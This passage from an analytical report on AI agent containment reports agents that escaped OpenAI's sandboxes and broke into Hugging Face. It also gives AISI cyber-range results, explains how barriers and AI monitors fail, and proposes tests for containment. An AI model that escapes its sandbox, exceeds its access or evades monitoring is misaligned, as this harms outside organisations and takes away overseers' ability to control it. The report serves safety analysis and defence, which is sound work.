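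Independent barriers can also become linked over time. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. A developer might verify in March that two barriers are separate, then connect both to a new maintenance tool in April. Developers therefore have to keep testing for shared flaws for as long as people use the container.

### How fast hacking skill is growing

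AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over one of these networks from start to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended.

By December, two models had solved a much harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The agents had to gain administrator control of a fictional company's research systems without human help.

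| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it to hold much longer.

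Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can usually do this, although they are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The test also had important limits, which Zorz sets out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

- No staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. The only active protection was automatic software on the machines.
- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
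- AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.
- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so it differed from most organisations' networks.

AISI adds that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could all improve the results.

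Zero Energy tests whether agents can break into a network rather than out of a container, but the obstacles are similar, because the July agents also had to gain credentials and administrator rights on machines they weren't supposed to control. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July break-in and never solved Zero Energy, while the next generation solved it every time. A barrier that contains one model may therefore fail against one the same company releases a few months later.

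The newest models still fail at some attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the hardest group.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have exceeded even that trend.

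Skills like these soon spread beyond a few companies. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed models in hacking by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The gap used to be six to ten months. A developer can decide how to contain its own closed model, but nobody can make every user of an open-weight model run it in a sandbox.

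### What defenders gain from the same models

People who build barriers can use the same models to find flaws first. As of November 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". But Horne also warned that incidents could rise steeply, because attackers can find old flaws at the same scale.

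A developer who fixes most of a container's flaws may still fail to contain the agents. Suppose the container has 20 flaws that an agent could use, and the developer has an independent 95% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that none remains is only 36%. A better search, with a 99% chance for each flaw, raises this to 82%. If the developer instead removes services that the agents don't need, leaving only five flaws to find, even the weaker search has a 77% chance of eliminating them all.

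David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI helps attackers more than defenders for now. He points out in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that an attack either works or fails, which gives an automated system a clear signal to work towards, but defence often has no such signal. A failed attack also has few consequences for the attacker, while a bad repair can shut down the business it was meant to protect. He concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action, and that organisations can't yet rely on AI agents to defend them.

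Both problems are smaller inside a container. The developer can define success precisely, for example that no data reaches an address outside a short list, and can check this automatically before every run. Such a check could have caught the configuration error in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. If the developer's software wrongly stops a run, the developer loses some computing time, whereas a hospital that wrongly shuts down its network may have to turn patients away.

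The developer also has advantages that most defenders lack. It owns the machines, decides what they connect to and can wipe them between runs. It can plant false credentials that trigger an alert when used, read the agents' written reasoning and attack copies of its container as often as it likes. If these were the only considerations, the developer should be able to contain the agents.

However, the agent needs only one way out, and the newest model may be a better hacker than anything the developer can use to test the container. The developer could use the new model itself to look for flaws, but would have to contain it first. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US standards, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI only where actions outside the test couldn't harm critical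 systems.

Defenders therefore have the greatest advantage in a small, disconnected test that they can stop at any time. Their advantage shrinks as the container gains connections and users, and it may disappear if other work depends on the system inside.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI set out its response to the break-in in August 2026, under four headings.

| Area | Commitment | Progress by late August |
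|---|---|---|
| Containment | Untrusted code runs in virtual machines behind two separate network limits, and high-risk work has no direct or indirect route to the internet | OpenAI had removed from its sandboxes the shared service that agents had misused, and was still building stronger isolation |
| Monitoring | AI monitors read models' reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The rule was in force, and OpenAI was extending it to more of its work |
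| Alignment | Training rewards agents for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions | OpenAI was adding many of these changes to its next models |
| Incident response | Clear rules determine who can stop a run and when they must | Serious alerts reached staff at any hour, but tools to halt evaluations across the company were unfinished |

OpenAI also locked away the weights of the research model behind most of the attack. It paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. In late August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company was rewriting its safety framework as part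 of what it described as a broader tightening of standards.

These commitments deal with specific failures. For example, OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it hadn't run them on the evaluations in which the agents escaped. It reports that its August monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at spotting such behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch behaviour nobody has seen before.

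Most public information about the implementation comes from OpenAI, so it is hard to judge how complete the work is. The commitments also have to cover more capable models. OpenAI rates a model as "Critical" for hacking if, for example, it can find and use unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model in November.

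Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Anthropic has since searched its records and published sandbox tests. These steps help to measure the problem, but they don't commit the company to stopping a run within a set time.

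Johnson also reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much material for people to read. The federal agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone. They recommend ten voluntary practices, from preparing for an incident to reporting it, which are the closest thing to a common standard. One of these is to verify containment after an incident before letting agents resume work. In July, OpenAI's agents were online again within about a day of a restart.

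### Time to detection

A container can fail without causing a disaster if people detect the breach and stop the agents before they do serious damage. A developer therefore needs a target for detection time as well as for the escape rate.

In July 2026, agents had internet access for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to uncover what they were doing. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting serious misbehaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This could take an hour, or longer if the monitor is slow to detect the problem. During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents averaged about 160 actions an hour.

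An hour is short compared with the fastest run on Zero Energy, but the margin is shrinking. The median time fell by almost two thirds between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and two more falls of the same proportion would bring it to about two hours. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. In December, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents, as Eddy reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026).

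Having many agents makes escape more likely, but it also makes detection easier. If ten agents each try to escape and a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, the chance that it misses all ten is about one in a thousand. One alert is enough if staff treat it as a warning about every agent of that kind, which OpenAI's staff didn't do with the alert of 27 June.

Detection can make up for weak barriers only where harm builds up slowly or people can reverse it. An agent can send out a password or publish a harmful file in seconds, too fast for any alarm to prevent it, and stopping the agent afterwards doesn't undo the damage.

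### Whether any container could be strong enough

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks AI companies haven't yet taken the precautions that other industries consider normal. She used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, where operators often physically disconnect important computers from the internet. In Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), she calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and points out that OpenAI's were never fully sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software.

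The July incident supports her view. OpenAI could have run the agents on disconnected machines with a fixed copy of the software they needed. That would have been inconvenient, but much less so than the investigation and the pause in training. Her standard is harder to apply to an agent that has to search the web or answer customers. Unlike a nuclear reactor, an AI agent can also look for gaps in the safety rules.

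Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, agrees that companies should strengthen containment, but warns that even best practices may not be "good enough". Zero Energy is some evidence for this. It followed many best practices in cyber defence, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the company tries to patch each way out of a sandbox, but that nobody can patch everything a creative AI could do.

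Khlaaf and Wildeford can both be right. The company broken into in July had left out known precautions, so the break-in provides little evidence about how well a container with all of them would work. Zero Energy had more of the precautions, but nobody was there to respond during the runs, most of which took many hours. We would learn much more about which warning matters most today by testing the same network with active defenders.

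Others accept that containment will eventually fail and value it for the time it provides. The containment guidelines of 2017 took this view, as did Bostrom. The amount of time depends on how much more capable agents could become before the container failed. As a rough illustration, suppose a container could hold agents able to complete hacking tasks eight times as long as today's agents can. If that length doubles every 4.7 months, the container would last about 14 months. At the earlier estimate of eight months, it would last two years. Developers would have to use that time for alignment research, because if they only built more capable models, they would reach the container's limit with the alignment problem still unsolved.

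Yampolskiy holds the most pessimistic view of superintelligence, which is that no container will work against a system far more capable than its builders. Nobody can test this directly, because no such system exists. A superintelligence might find gaps that people can't imagine, but that doesn't mean every container would fail. A program can't send data over a missing cable, however intelligent it is, but intelligence may help it persuade someone to connect one. The pessimistic view is therefore most convincing for systems that people use and listen to, which are the systems that companies want to sell.

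Organisations that use AI agents now have to decide how much to allow for failure. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and partner agencies in five countries advised organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience and reversibility over efficiency. A hospital that follows this advice would assess how quickly it could recover if an agent escaped, as well as how likely an escape was.

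### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose a critical safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion, according to Booth. OpenAI therefore did not have to disclose the July break-in under these laws. Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI argues that the threshold is so high that companies will report only the gravest cases. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure.

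The reporting threshold matters for containment because people need records of small failures to estimate how often barriers fail. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason. If companies have to report only catastrophes, outsiders can't tell whether sandboxes fail once in a thousand runs or once in a million.

At the federal level, the October practices include notifying the government of incidents, but companies can ignore these practices. Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

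### What containment research would have to achieve

Each of these targets comes with a test that a container could fail. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **A low escape rate.** Testers instruct the strongest available model to escape from a copy of the container, in a setting where success would harm nobody. Combined with tests of each layer and of their shared parts, the results support a chance of escape below 1% over 30,000 runs.
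2. **Independent layers.** Testers receive full control of one layer, and the others still hold. They repeat this for every layer, and for every account or service that two layers share.
3. **Separate runs.** Testers leave a harmless message in one run, and no agent in any other run can find it, even weeks later.
4. **Fast detection.** A team stages break-ins at random times, including nights and weekends, without warning the staff on duty. The staff detect 99% of them within half an hour, about a tenth of the time that the fastest run on Zero Energy took.
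5. **Reliable shutdown.** Operators can stop every run of a chosen model within minutes, even if nobody answers the first alert. They can then account for every copy of the model and cancel every credential it used.
6. **Complete recovery.** One team hides accounts and files throughout a test system, as an intruder might. Another team finds all of them before agents resume work.
7. **Active defence.** AISI or a similar body repeats its hardest network test with defenders present, and they stop the newest models in nearly every run.
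8. **Room for the next model.** Before running a new model, the developer attacks the container with the previous one, helped by human experts and a budget many times larger than usual. The container holds against this stand-in for a more capable attacker.
9. **Everyday use.** Researchers do several months of normal work inside the container without switching it off, and an outside auditor checks every exception they made.
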